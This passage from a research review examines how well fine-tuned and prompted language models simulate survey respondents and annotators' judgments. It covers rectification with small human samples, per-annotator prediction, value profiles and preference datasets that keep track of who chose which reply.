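A fuller experiment would train three copies of one model on data from the same respondents, using answer shares for the first, individual answers for the second and preference pairs (with DPO) for the third. Researchers would record each copy's top answers and full probabilities on both familiar and new questions. If only the DPO copy had too little spread in its probabilities, the preference objective would be the cause. If all three had enough spread on familiar questions but too little on new ones, the problem would be generalisation. Repeating the experiment with broad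 groups instead of detailed personas would show whether rare prompts add to the overconfidence.

Fine-tuned models can vary their answers about as much as people do and still put too many or too few respondents at particular points on the scale. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, fine-tuning raised the average variance of the answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 among residents. But the simulated and real distributions still differed in a statistical test on at least 21 of the 22 questions, compared with 20 before fine-tuning.

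### Links between answers to different questions

Williams and colleagues compared two ways of making the same small model, Phi-3-mini, answer as members of ten groups. One was a persona prompt such as "a person that identifies as female". The other was OpinionGPT, which has a separate adapter for each group, trained on a Reddit forum for that group. On single questions, the adapters came closer to the human survey answers, with an average distance of 0.198 of the scale, compared with 0.219 for persona prompts. The adapters also gave more varied answers, often more varied than people's, while persona prompts gave too little variety.

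Williams and colleagues compared the links between questions using the method from the first section, which measures how the ten groups' average answers to 175 questions rise and fall together. For example, if the groups that care most about family also respect authority the most, the correlation between those two questions is close to 1.

The correlations between all pairs of questions form a matrix with 15,225 different pairs. The researchers also grouped the questions into 12 topics and repeated the analysis. In the table below, the pattern match is the correlation between the human and simulated matrices, so 1 is perfect. The typical gap is the root mean square difference between their corresponding entries, so 0 is perfect.

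| | Pattern match, questions | Typical gap, questions | Pattern match, topics | Typical gap, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT adapters | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Human averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the survey | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Persona prompts matched the pattern better, but both methods did very badly. A correlation of 0.158 means the simulated links account for about 2.5% of the variation in the real ones. On single questions, the adapters had the smaller typical gap, so the better method depends on the measure. Persona prompts did better on both measures only when the questions were grouped by topic.

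Williams and colleagues suggest that the adapters lose the links because each was trained separately. If one forum's style makes its adapter give higher numbers on many unrelated questions, those questions will appear correlated. Persona prompts all use the same weights, which may keep the answers for different groups more comparable.

This is weak evidence about survey fine-tuning, because OpinionGPT was trained on Reddit posts, not survey answers. People who post in a forum for Germans or for women are also not a representative sample of either group. The model is small, and reversing the order of the answer options moved its average answers by about a fifth of the scale, as much as the average error on single questions. The researchers reversed the order in half the prompts to balance out this effect, but a stronger model might give a different result.

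Other studies suggest that the problem isn't specific to Reddit data or to fine-tuning. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared four families of prompted models with the World Values Survey and found that models can agree closely with human answers on average even when the correlations between answers differ. According to a review of earlier work in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models predict fairly well which attitudes go together in a population, but simulated respondents' answers still don't reliably reproduce those links. In one case it cites, simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated, and DPO only partly corrected this.

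The questionnaire experiments described in the previous section give more direct evidence about training on survey answers. Huang and colleagues measured each method's excess error, meaning how far its error exceeded the difference between two random human samples. On new questions about values, training Qwen on one question at a time removed only 29% of the prompted model's excess error in consistency, while the combined method removed 86%. Researchers who have each person's full set of answers can therefore avoid most of this loss.

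## Comparisons under a small budget of human answers

A pollster with a few hundred answers to a new question can report them directly, train a model on them, put them in the prompt, or use them for rectification, which measures the model's error and subtracts it. Rectification works with any model, however biased, as long as the people who answered are a random sample of the population.

### How rectification works

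Suppose a pollster has demographic records for a whole population and has a model predict each person's answer to a question. The average prediction is 3.8. A random sample of 100 people also answers the question. The model's average prediction for these people is 3.7, but their real average is 3.2, so the model overestimates by 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from 3.8 gives a corrected estimate of 3.3.

Adding 0.1 to the sample's 3.2 gives the same result. The 0.1 is the difference between the model's predictions for everyone and for the sample. The model predicts slightly lower answers for these 100 people than for the population, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many people who give low answers, and the correction adjusts for that. The model's general tendency to overestimate affects both predictions, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

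In general, the estimate is

ȳ + λ (m_all − m_sample),

where ȳ is the sample's real average, m_all and m_sample are the model's average predictions for everyone and for the sample, and λ is a tuning weight between 0 and 1. In the example, λ = 1 gives 3.3, λ = 0.3 gives 3.23, and λ = 0 ignores the model and gives 3.2. The estimate is right on average at any fixed λ, but its precision varies. If the population is much larger than the sample of n people, its variance is about

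Var(y − λŷ) / n,

where y is a person's answer and ŷ is the model's prediction for that person. The variance is lowest when λ equals Cov(y, ŷ) / Var(ŷ), which the pollster can estimate from the sample.

Suppose a pollster surveys 100 people, and their answers and the model's predictions each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3. With full weight on the predictions, Var(y − ŷ) is 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the model makes the estimate worse, only as precise as a survey of 71 people without the model. With the best weight, 0.3, the variance falls to 0.91, and the estimate is as precise as a survey of 110 people. This equivalent number of people is the *effective sample size*. With the best weight, it is n/(1 − ρ²), where n is the number of people surveyed and ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as surveying a third more people, and a correlation of 0.2 has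 the same effect as surveying only 4% more.

The gain therefore depends on how well the predictions separate people who give high answers from those who give low ones. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* that a model which predicts the population average for everyone gives a good estimate by itself but adds essentially nothing to a correction.

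Rectification can also correct a value distribution, because the share of people who choose an option is the average of a variable that is 1 for those who choose it and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of the population and 28% of the sample will choose an option, but 40% of the sample does. The fully weighted estimate adds the 12-point difference in the sample to the 30% predicted for the population, giving 42%. The pollster repeats this for each option.

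### What correction adds to the sample

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested rectification on three questions from two American panel surveys. One asked what people had eaten in the past 24 hours, from which the researchers calculated calories. The other two, from Pew, asked whether people live better than their parents did at the same age and how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of their decisions.

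The researchers generated answers in four ways with small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. Two methods prompted the model, one with demographic facts and one with a persona that a language model wrote from the person's earlier answers. The other two fine-tuned the model, either on earlier waves of the same survey or on SubPOP, the collection of answer shares from other Pew polls. The researchers then corrected each estimate with answers from 100 people. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true average.

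| Source of the simulated answers | No correction | Full weight | Tuned weight | Gain in effective sample size, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 56% | 11% | 4% | 4% |
| Persona from earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Trained on the survey's own history | 35% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Trained on SubPOP | 86% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

Without correction, none of the methods was usable. On the standard-of-living question, random answers came within 2.3% of the true average, while the four methods missed it by 34% to 50%. SubPOP's high average error comes mostly from the diet question, which required the models to write a food diary. Training on multiple-choice opinion polls evidently did not prepare them for this, and the error was 181%, compared with 45% and 33% on the Pew questions.

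Most of the drop to between 3% and 5% comes from having asked 100 people rather than from the models. The tuned weights averaged about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates stayed close to the sample averages. The results table has no row for those averages alone. If answers about living standards had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, for example, a sample of 100 would typically miss the true average of 3.16 by about 3% without any model.

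The gain in effective sample size is a better measure of the model's contribution. An average gain of 7% is equivalent to adding seven respondents to a sample of 100. Personas produced the largest gain of any method on any question, 14% on the diet question, but gained only 1% on the Supreme Court question. Giving the model full weight reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average, so tuning the weight is essential.

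Three questions are too few to show how large the gain usually is, but gains were also small in broader tests. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied rectification to 83 outcomes, 37 from the General Social Survey and 46 from a national health survey, using census records for the population's demographics. The best language models raised the effective sample size for average answers by 2.8% on opinions and 2.6% on health. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier survey waves raised it by 7.5% and 12.2%.

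A language model has an advantage when a question is new and there are no earlier survey waves to learn from. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at about 0.44 with people's answers. A statistical model reached only 0.33 after training on 100 answers and needed about 1,000 to match the language model. Health is easier to predict from demographics than most opinions are, so the advantage may be smaller for questions about values.

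Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested tuned correction on 68 questions that GPT-4o had answered as digital twins and 133 election-survey questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered. With the same number of respondents for every question, it reduced squared error by 3.6% on the first set and 1.5% on the second. The best weight on the model's answers was zero for 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133, so using those answers did not improve the estimates for about a third of the questions.

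They reduced the error more by changing how many people answered each question. If all questions matter equally and cost the same to ask, the number of respondents should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after correction. For two questions with remaining variances of 0.4 and 0.9, a budget of 500 answers should be split 200 to 300. A program trained on past surveys predicted these variances from the wording of each question. Allocating respondents according to these predictions brought the total reduction in squared error to 11.4% and 10.5%. Some of the improvement may not require a language model, since questions with more varied answers also get more respondents under classical sampling theory.

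### Dividing answers between training and correction

Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using 800 for fine-tuning gave the largest gain in effective sample size, but with more error and much more uncertainty. They recommend using most of the answers for correction, about 60% to 80% in this experiment. The recommendation is based on one question about food, so the exact split may not apply to questions about values.

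The people whose answers train the model have to be separate from the people whose answers correct it. If a model has memorised the answers of the 100 people in the earlier example, it predicts their average of 3.2 exactly and appears to have no error. The fully weighted correction then leaves the population estimate at 3.8. Choi and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model on a small pilot sample of a Korean survey and tried to correct it with the same people's answers. The model's average rating of false claims was 1.57 before correction and 1.58 afterwards, while the true average was 2.04.

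Using the whole budget for training is risky even with larger samples. Huang and colleagues trained models on samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people and checked how often the models' estimates were closer to the full survey than the sample itself was. Ordinary survey fine-tuning improved on the sample for only 48% to 63% of demographic groups, depending on the survey. Their Distribution Shift Alignment, which also uses differences between groups, did so for 94% to 99%. A pollster who uses ordinary fine-tuning can't tell whether it improved the estimate for a given group without collecting more data.

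Training may be the better choice when the people who answered are not a random sample. Rectification assumes that the model's average error is the same in the sample as in the population, which may be false if only students answered. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) reports that small models fine-tuned on non-random samples, some made up entirely of students, predicted vote shares better than prompted models, including GPT-4o. The advantage shrank when the training samples were extremely small.

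### Three methods with a pilot of 74 people

Choi and colleagues compared prompting, rectification and fine-tuning using the same pilot sample. The sample came from a May 2020 survey in South Korea, in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half true and half false. The pilot contained 74 of these people, and the researchers tested the methods on the other 1,392. They gave each person a discernment score, the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones.

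*Marginal fidelity* is how closely the distribution of simulated scores matches the real one, measured by W1. *Structural fidelity* is how well the simulation reproduces the relationships between discernment and 12 characteristics such as age, education and skepticism. It equals 1 only if the simulated relationships have the right direction and strength. *Individual fidelity* is the correlation between each person's real and simulated scores.

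| Method | Marginal (0 is best) | Structural (1 is best) | Individual (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| All claims at once, with five people from the pilot as examples | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| One claim at a time, with five people from the pilot as examples | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned to write the answer | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
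| Fine-tuned with a classifier | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The best method trained an adapter together with a *classifier*, a small added network that chooses among the answer options instead of writing one out. It clearly beat prompting for one claim at a time only on marginal fidelity, since the confidence intervals overlap on the other two measures. Its individual correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people. Without the classifier, the adapter did not have this advantage, so the benefit of fine-tuning on so few people depended on a technical choice that a pollster could easily get wrong. Each result comes from a single training run and a single draw of the pilot.

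Human examples in the prompt improved marginal fidelity, but when the model rated one claim at a time, they lowered structural fidelity from 0.80 to 0.61. Examples from five people may show a model how widely answers vary, but not how they relate to skepticism or education.

These rows leave out rectification because it produces corrected averages, not simulated people. It moved the most biased prompt's average rating of false claims from 1.77 to 2.12, much closer to the true 2.04. But it moved another prompt's average away from the true value, from 2.02 to 2.11. The corrected averages for all four prompts fell between 2.11 and 2.12, whatever the model had predicted, so the correction was probably returning roughly the pilot's average, including its sampling error.

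The best fine-tuned model had a structural fidelity of 0.85 overall, but only 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69 and 0.40 for conservatives. The test included only 215 conservatives, so the confidence interval for their group runs from 0 to 0.65. Choi and colleagues call these gaps suggestive.

### Learning a correction from other questions

If a new question has no human answers, a pollster can learn a correction from questions that have them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 models in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, using a regression that predicts human answer shares from the model's. If a model gives four options 60/20/20/0 and people give them 25/50/10/15, the regression learns from four pairs, such as 60 and 25. They then used the regression to adjust the model's shares on new questions and rescaled the results to add up to 100%.

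Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means W1 is zero. Across three surveys, the regression raised scores by 16.3 points on average and improved 94.8% of the combinations of model, survey and method. Most of the gain came from correcting poor starting points. The gain was about 5 points for the main models when they stated percentages, which was already the most accurate method.

Between one and ten training examples were often enough, but each example is the full distribution of a group's answers to a question, which may take hundreds of interviews to measure.

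The regression may also have learned little about opinions. On the World Values Survey questions, with no group named in the prompt, 9 of the 15 main combinations of model and method got exactly the same score, 80.3. That could happen if the regression disregarded the model's output and simply predicted a uniform distribution. Such predictions would also fit the uneven results across regions. When the models stated percentages for a survey about science and health, the average score rose after regression from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa, where the models had done badly, but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand.

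### Treating the model as extra respondents

Bang and colleagues combine a model with a sample more directly, by counting the model's estimate as a fixed number of respondents. Suppose 40% of 100 people support a policy, the model estimates 60%, and past surveys show that its estimates are about as accurate as a sample of 25. The combined estimate is (100 × 40 + 25 × 60) / 125, or 44%. In tests on surveys not used to set the weights, adding 16 models in this way made samples of 5, 20 and 100 people as accurate as samples of 29, 43 and 123. Claude Fable 5.2 alone was as accurate as 23 respondents, and the other 15 models added almost nothing to that.

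Pooling suits very small samples better than rectification does, because it adds about the same number of respondents whatever the sample size, while rectification adds a percentage. At a gain of 3%, rectification would need a sample of about 770 people to add 23 respondents. This comparison is rough because the rectification studies used older models. Pooling is riskier on any one question because it mixes the model's bias into the estimate, as in the move from 40% to 44%. It is more accurate on average over many questions, but the usual margin of error no longer applies.

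For a long questionnaire, the pollster must also choose between asking every question and asking more people only some of them. With an average of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and pooling the results with Fable 5.2 was worth 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half the questions and putting their answers in the prompt for the other half was worth 72, so answers to the question itself are more useful than answers to related ones.

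When a question has to be left out, answers to related questions work best in the prompt. In one comparison, putting real results from half of a poll in the prompt made Fable 5.2's estimates for the other half worth 54 respondents. Using the same results to correct the estimates afterwards made them worth only 38 with simple arithmetic and 34 with a trained statistical model. The results in the prompt don't need to be very precise, since results from samples of 100 people kept most of the benefit.

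### What correction leaves unrepaired

Rectification corrects an estimate about a population but does not change the model's individual answers, so the corrected average can be accurate even when those answers are not. On the diet question, the model trained on the survey's own history misjudged each person's intake by 815 calories on average, in a population that averages 1,766. Any errors in the spread of the answers, or in the correlations between answers to different questions, also remain.

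Each new quantity needs its own correction, because a shift that corrects the overall average can make the estimate for one group worse. Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the simulated answers on diet by the amount that corrected the overall average, then measured the error in seven groups. The error fell in six groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A single shift can't fix a model that overestimates one group and underestimates another. Correcting each group separately can fix this, but it requires enough real answers from each group, and 100 human answers rarely include enough from a small minority.

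Rectification can also correct estimates of relationships between variables, but Wei and Zhu found that it generally improved estimates of how sex, age, education and race relate to an outcome less than it improved estimates of the average. For a model that has to answer follow-up questions, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the available human answers for fine-tuning, because only training changes the model's later answers.

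## Studies of annotators' judgments and preferences

The human data that shapes assistants comes mainly from annotators who rate texts or choose between a model's replies, and much less from surveys. Like survey respondents, annotators disagree, and one person may rate a comment as toxic while another finds it harmless. Developers often average the ratings or take a majority vote, which removes the disagreement before training begins. To preserve it, researchers have tried to predict each person's judgments from a description of the person or from that person's earlier ratings.

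### What a description of the annotator can explain

A persona can improve predictions only if the facts in it are related to how people rate. Hu and Collier measured this relation in ten datasets in which several people rated the same texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. Their regression separates the effect of the text from that of the annotator's recorded characteristics. The characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings and the text explained up to about 70%, while at least a quarter was unexplained in every dataset. By comparison, respondents' characteristics and attitudes explained 72% of the variance in votes in the 2012 US presidential election, the kind of question on which silicon samples first succeeded.

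Hu and Collier then had six large models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, predict individual ratings in four of the collections, with and without a persona in the prompt. The effects were small and mixed. On one toxicity collection, personas reduced the average error by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but the predictions explained slightly less of the variance than those made without personas. The personas probably made the models' overall level of severity more realistic without helping them distinguish between annotators. GPT-4, the most accurate of the six, did slightly worse with personas on three of the four collections.

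Personas helped most on texts where annotators often disagreed, but only slightly. A persona could move a prediction from 3 to 4, but rarely from 0 to 4.

A further test used 21 questions from an American election survey, some much easier than others to predict from personal characteristics. The more variance a regression explained, the more the prompted models explained too, and one of the best explained 81% as much as the regression. When the regression explained less than a tenth of the variance, the models often explained none. In nine of the ten rating collections, the regression explains less than a tenth. All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer ones may use a persona better, but they are still limited by the information it contains, some of which a linear regression may miss.

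### Learning the annotator instead of the group

Training might teach a model links between demographics and ratings that prompting fails to draw out. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

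On new texts rated by annotators from the training data, adding demographics improved the predictions, and the trained models clearly beat a prompted version of Llama 3. Adding the annotator's ID number helped much more, and adding demographics to the ID brought no further gain. For annotators absent from the training data, neither demographics nor IDs gave a meaningful improvement over the text alone. An ID can't help with a new annotator, but demographics should help if the model has learned how they relate to ratings, so it had apparently learned very little about that.

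Orlikowski and colleagues found that, among familiar annotators, demographics helped mostly with people whose combination of facts was unique, and brought no consistent gain for people with common combinations. In the sentiment data, 86 annotators were white women in their fifties with some college education, while only one was a Black woman in her seventies with a graduate degree, so those four facts were enough to identify her. In a study that tested only familiar annotators, the gain would have been mistaken for knowledge about social groups.

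Training on IDs also brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the real one, especially for texts that divided the annotators. This could help a company estimate how a fixed panel of raters would react to new texts. It does not help with a population whose members have supplied no ratings. All the annotators were from the United States, so the results don't show whether differences between countries are easier to learn.

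### Value profiles

A model can adapt to a new annotator if the prompt contains some of that person's earlier ratings, which carry information that an ID number lacks. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with two shorter descriptions, the person's demographics and a *value profile*, which lists the values and beliefs that Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred from the person's ratings. A profile of someone who rates conversations for toxicity might include "high tolerance for offensive language" or "sensitivity to potential harm, even if unintentional".

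The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 2 9B to predict ratings from each kind of description and tested it on people who were not in the training data. They measured *usable information*, the amount by which a description lowers the average loss (−log p) compared with a model trained without any information about the person. Raising p, the predicted probability of the person's actual rating, from 50% to 55% lowers the loss by about 0.10.

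| Usable information about the person | Political survey (OpinionQA) | Hate speech | Toxicity of chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded demographics | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Value profile | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Demographics and value profile | 0.158 | 0.059 | 0.070 |
| The person's own earlier ratings | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

On hate speech and toxicity, demographics gave almost no information about a person's ratings, and one earlier rating by the same person gave more (0.016 and 0.025) than all the demographics together. The value profiles kept 71% to 76% of the information in the earlier ratings across the three tasks. They are also easier to inspect, so a person could read and correct the profile a system has made of them. But the inferred values are guesses, since different beliefs can lead to the same ratings.

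Even a person's own ratings lowered the loss by only 14% to 16%. Some of the remaining loss must arise because people don't always give the same text the same rating twice. The toxicity figures are less certain because that data includes only 160 raters.

Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to sort people into groups. Their method picks a few profiles and assigns each person to the one that best predicts some of that person's ratings. On toxicity, two such groups provided 0.064 of usable information, 60% of what people's own ratings provided, while country of residence provided 0.002. The groups differed mainly in sensitivity to offensive language and cut across age, gender, race and education. On the political survey, the groups closely followed ideology, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. On hate speech, two groups provided no usable information, and eight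 provided less than half of what people's own ratings did.

Fine-tuning was important even with a good description in the prompt. When the researchers gave value profiles to models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, the assistant version of Gemma was more accurate than the base model on five of six datasets, but the base model had the lower loss on four. The assistant again chose well but with too much confidence. The fine-tuned models gave the best predictions and the most realistic probabilities.

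### Whether surveys are different

In the political survey, by contrast, demographics carried slightly more information than value profiles, but most of it came from variables closely related to values. Political ideology alone carried 0.091 and party 0.069, while sex, education and income carried 0.002 each and race 0.004. A model given only the identity variables gained 0.015, compared with 0.106 for one given only the value-related variables. Demographics in the narrow sense therefore explain little about individuals in either kind of data.

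Prompting experiments on surveys have found similar results. Kambhatla and colleagues compared prompts that named a demographic group with prompts that didn't, using their 0-to-100 scale. Averaged over their main models and three surveys, naming the group raised the score by 1.0 point when the models stated percentages, by 2.3 points when the researchers sampled answers to reworded prompts, and not at all when they repeated the same prompt.

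Individual data also helps in both settings, as it did in the more successful tests of digital twins. The amount needed depends on the topic. On the political survey, matching a demographic record that included party and ideology took between eight and sixteen of a person's own answers.

Group differences still matter to a pollster. If two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, group membership explains only 1% of the variance between people. Knowing a person's group therefore barely helps to predict their rating, but a model that ignored group membership would get the difference between the two groups wrong. Group labels are a poor substitute for individual data mainly when the model has to produce believable individuals or the full spread of views within a group.

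### What a single reward model hides

Choices between replies affect an assistant's behaviour more than ratings of comments do, because developers fit reward models to those choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people prefer a reply that affirms their faith, while others prefer secular comfort.

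Suppose 60% of annotators are secular and choose the secular reply 90% of the time, while the other 40% are religious and choose the spiritual reply 90% of the time. In the pooled data, the secular reply wins 58% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so a reward model fitted to these choices scores it higher by log(58/42), or 0.32. The model would learn the same gap if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the secular reply 58% of the time. A separate reward model for each group would learn a gap of 2.2 in favor of the reply that group prefers.

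The pooled score thus makes a sharp division look like a mild preference for the majority's choice, which preference training then amplifies. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply and β = 5, the trained model would give the secular reply 83% of the time, to religious and secular users alike. If the dataset doesn't record who made each choice, a developer can't tell from this comparison whether the population is divided or indifferent.

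### Datasets that keep track of who chose what

Two public datasets preserve this information. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants first described themselves, their values and what they wanted from a language model, then held conversations on topics of their choice, some deliberately about values or controversial issues. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a sliding scale.

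The participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were much more divided over whether it should reflect their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). Their stated priorities were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply, so asking people what they want from a model is a poor substitute for observing which replies they choose.

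PRISM was the hardest to predict of the two-option datasets that Sorensen and colleagues compared. A model without information about the person picked the preferred reply 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Demographics raised this to 58.6% and value profiles to 60.4%, but the results were noisy. The test paired each person's favorite reply with the runner-up, which makes the choice hard to predict, and the median participant held only six conversations.

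Zhang and colleagues built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

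The last row matters most for value distributions. In PRISM, each person wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same set of replies. Community Alignment has thousands of prompts for which a researcher can count how many people preferred each reply. For 44% of comparisons, the annotators also explained their choice in their own words. Anthropic's older dataset of helpful and harmless replies has 169,352 comparisons, but they come from 115 annotators, and the dataset doesn't record who made which choice.

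### Too little variety in the replies

Keeping annotators' identities is not enough if all the replies they can choose from express similar values. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For everyday requests such as travel advice, participants chose among a balanced reply, two replies with opposite values and a standard reply from Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the values came from the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map, traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed.

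People's choices spread widely around the balanced position in every country. Almost all of the models' English replies leaned toward secular and self-expression values, compared with only 41% of the human scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

The 41% is a rough figure. Each person made about 14 choices across the two axes, so some of the spread between people is chance. The main analysis also excludes cases where people preferred the standard Llama reply, so it may understate satisfaction with current models. These limitations don't as easily account for the near absence of traditional replies.

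Preference datasets usually get their options by sampling several replies at a high temperature. If a model writes a traditional reply 4% of the time, only 15% of sets of four independent samples will contain at least one (1 − 0.96⁴). Zhang and colleagues found traditional replies in 15% of sets on average, and replies with survival values in 30%. Higher temperatures did not reliably help, because random variation in wording often leaves the values unchanged.

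A simple prompt worked much better. The researchers asked models to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival reply to 53%. The researchers call this method *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The models could evidently write such replies but rarely did so by default. Community Alignment uses this method for most of its replies, although at these rates many sets would still lack a traditional or survival reply.

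### What training can learn from the choices

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extra variety matters for training. They compared three sets of replies to the opening prompts from PRISM. One set came from a single Llama model sampled at temperature 1, one was PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and one came from the same Llama model given the prompt for diverse values. GPT-4o then simulated an annotator who always prefers one of the four poles, such as traditional values. The researchers used its choices to steer two Llama models by prompting with ten examples, by supervised fine-tuning, by DPO and by GRPO.

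With replies sampled in the usual way, none of the four methods steered the models effectively. The fine-tuned models' replies beat the original model's about half the time, as expected by chance. With the diverse replies, they won about 70% to 90% of the time, and prompting with examples also improved. One model with the right prompt produced more useful training data than 21 models sampled independently, so the variety of the replies mattered more than the number of models.

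The experiment shows that ordinary datasets can lack the information needed to learn a value. But its simulated annotator was perfectly one-sided and judged both the training data and the final models, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can recover real people's mixed and inconsistent preferences from the better dataset.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a separate transformer to the language model to predict how much a group will like the model's responses. This module trains on several groups, using some of each group's known preferences to predict the others. It can then adapt to a new group from a few examples without further fine-tuning. In tests on individual users, countries and US demographic groups, the method was more accurate than putting examples in the prompt or fine-tuning for each group, and it needed fewer preferences from each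 group and less computing power. Its advantage comes from using a group's actual preferences rather than its name, which fits the evidence from annotators.

A developer could also fit one reward model per demographic group. Whether this preserves disagreement depends on how well the groups match the real divisions. In the example of the grieving user, religion separates the two sides almost perfectly. If the developer instead has two age groups, in which 62% and 54% of people prefer the secular reply, both reward models favor that reply. If the two replies start out equally likely and β = 5, training would raise the secular reply's share to 92% for the first group and 69% for the second. The spiritual reply would become too rare in both groups, and the difference between the groups would grow from 8 points to 23.

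Groups formed from people's own ratings, like those in the toxicity data, would be a better basis for such reward models than age or gender. However, the developer needs several ratings from each person before assigning them to a group. The developer also has to decide which group's preferences apply when an assistant has no information about its user, which stance-distribution matching leaves open too.

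## Tests on new polls and on free-form behaviour

Most of the evidence so far comes from published multiple-choice questions, which raises two doubts. A poll's results may have been in a model's training data, so a close match could reflect memory rather than knowledge of how people think. And a model that picks realistic options on a questionnaire may write or act quite differently without options to choose from. These doubts matter in practice because some companies already ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people, as Pew Research Center noted in a 2026 question-and-answer piece.

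### Memory and new questions

Models learn from news articles and encyclopedia entries, many of which contain election returns and poll results, so they may have already seen the results they are asked to predict. The early test of GPT-3 on the 2020 presidential vote avoided this problem because the model came out before the election, but its prompts gave each person's party and ideology. Peng and colleagues also tested digital twins on new questions, in 19 preregistered studies, and found that the twins' answers correlated only weakly with people's answers.

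A new poll may repeat an old question. If it asks whether people approve of the president, last month's published figure will be close to the answer, but a question about a proposed change to housing rules has no earlier figure to go by. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a test with one question about approval of Donald Trump, one about which party people would vote for, and a new one about housing zoning. The estimated approval rating was off by about four percentage points, but the results quickly became unreliable beyond the overall figures for approval and party vote.

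Even on familiar questions, a model can get the total right while getting many individual answers wrong. In the same test, the model gave an approving answer for about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump. If 55% of the public disapproved, those mistakes alone would raise the model's estimate of approval by 11 points, so mistakes in the other direction must have offset much of the effect.

Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* gives similar figures for the firm's first experiment. Errors on frequently asked political questions stayed within four points, but they averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest ones. Some of those larger errors come from sampling error in the human survey, which is greatest for small groups.

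Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it might be tempted to pick questions that models get wrong. In a December 2025 test that reduces this risk, the firm invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 American adults, and had a model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that the model failed to reproduce people's answers on both political and non-political questions.

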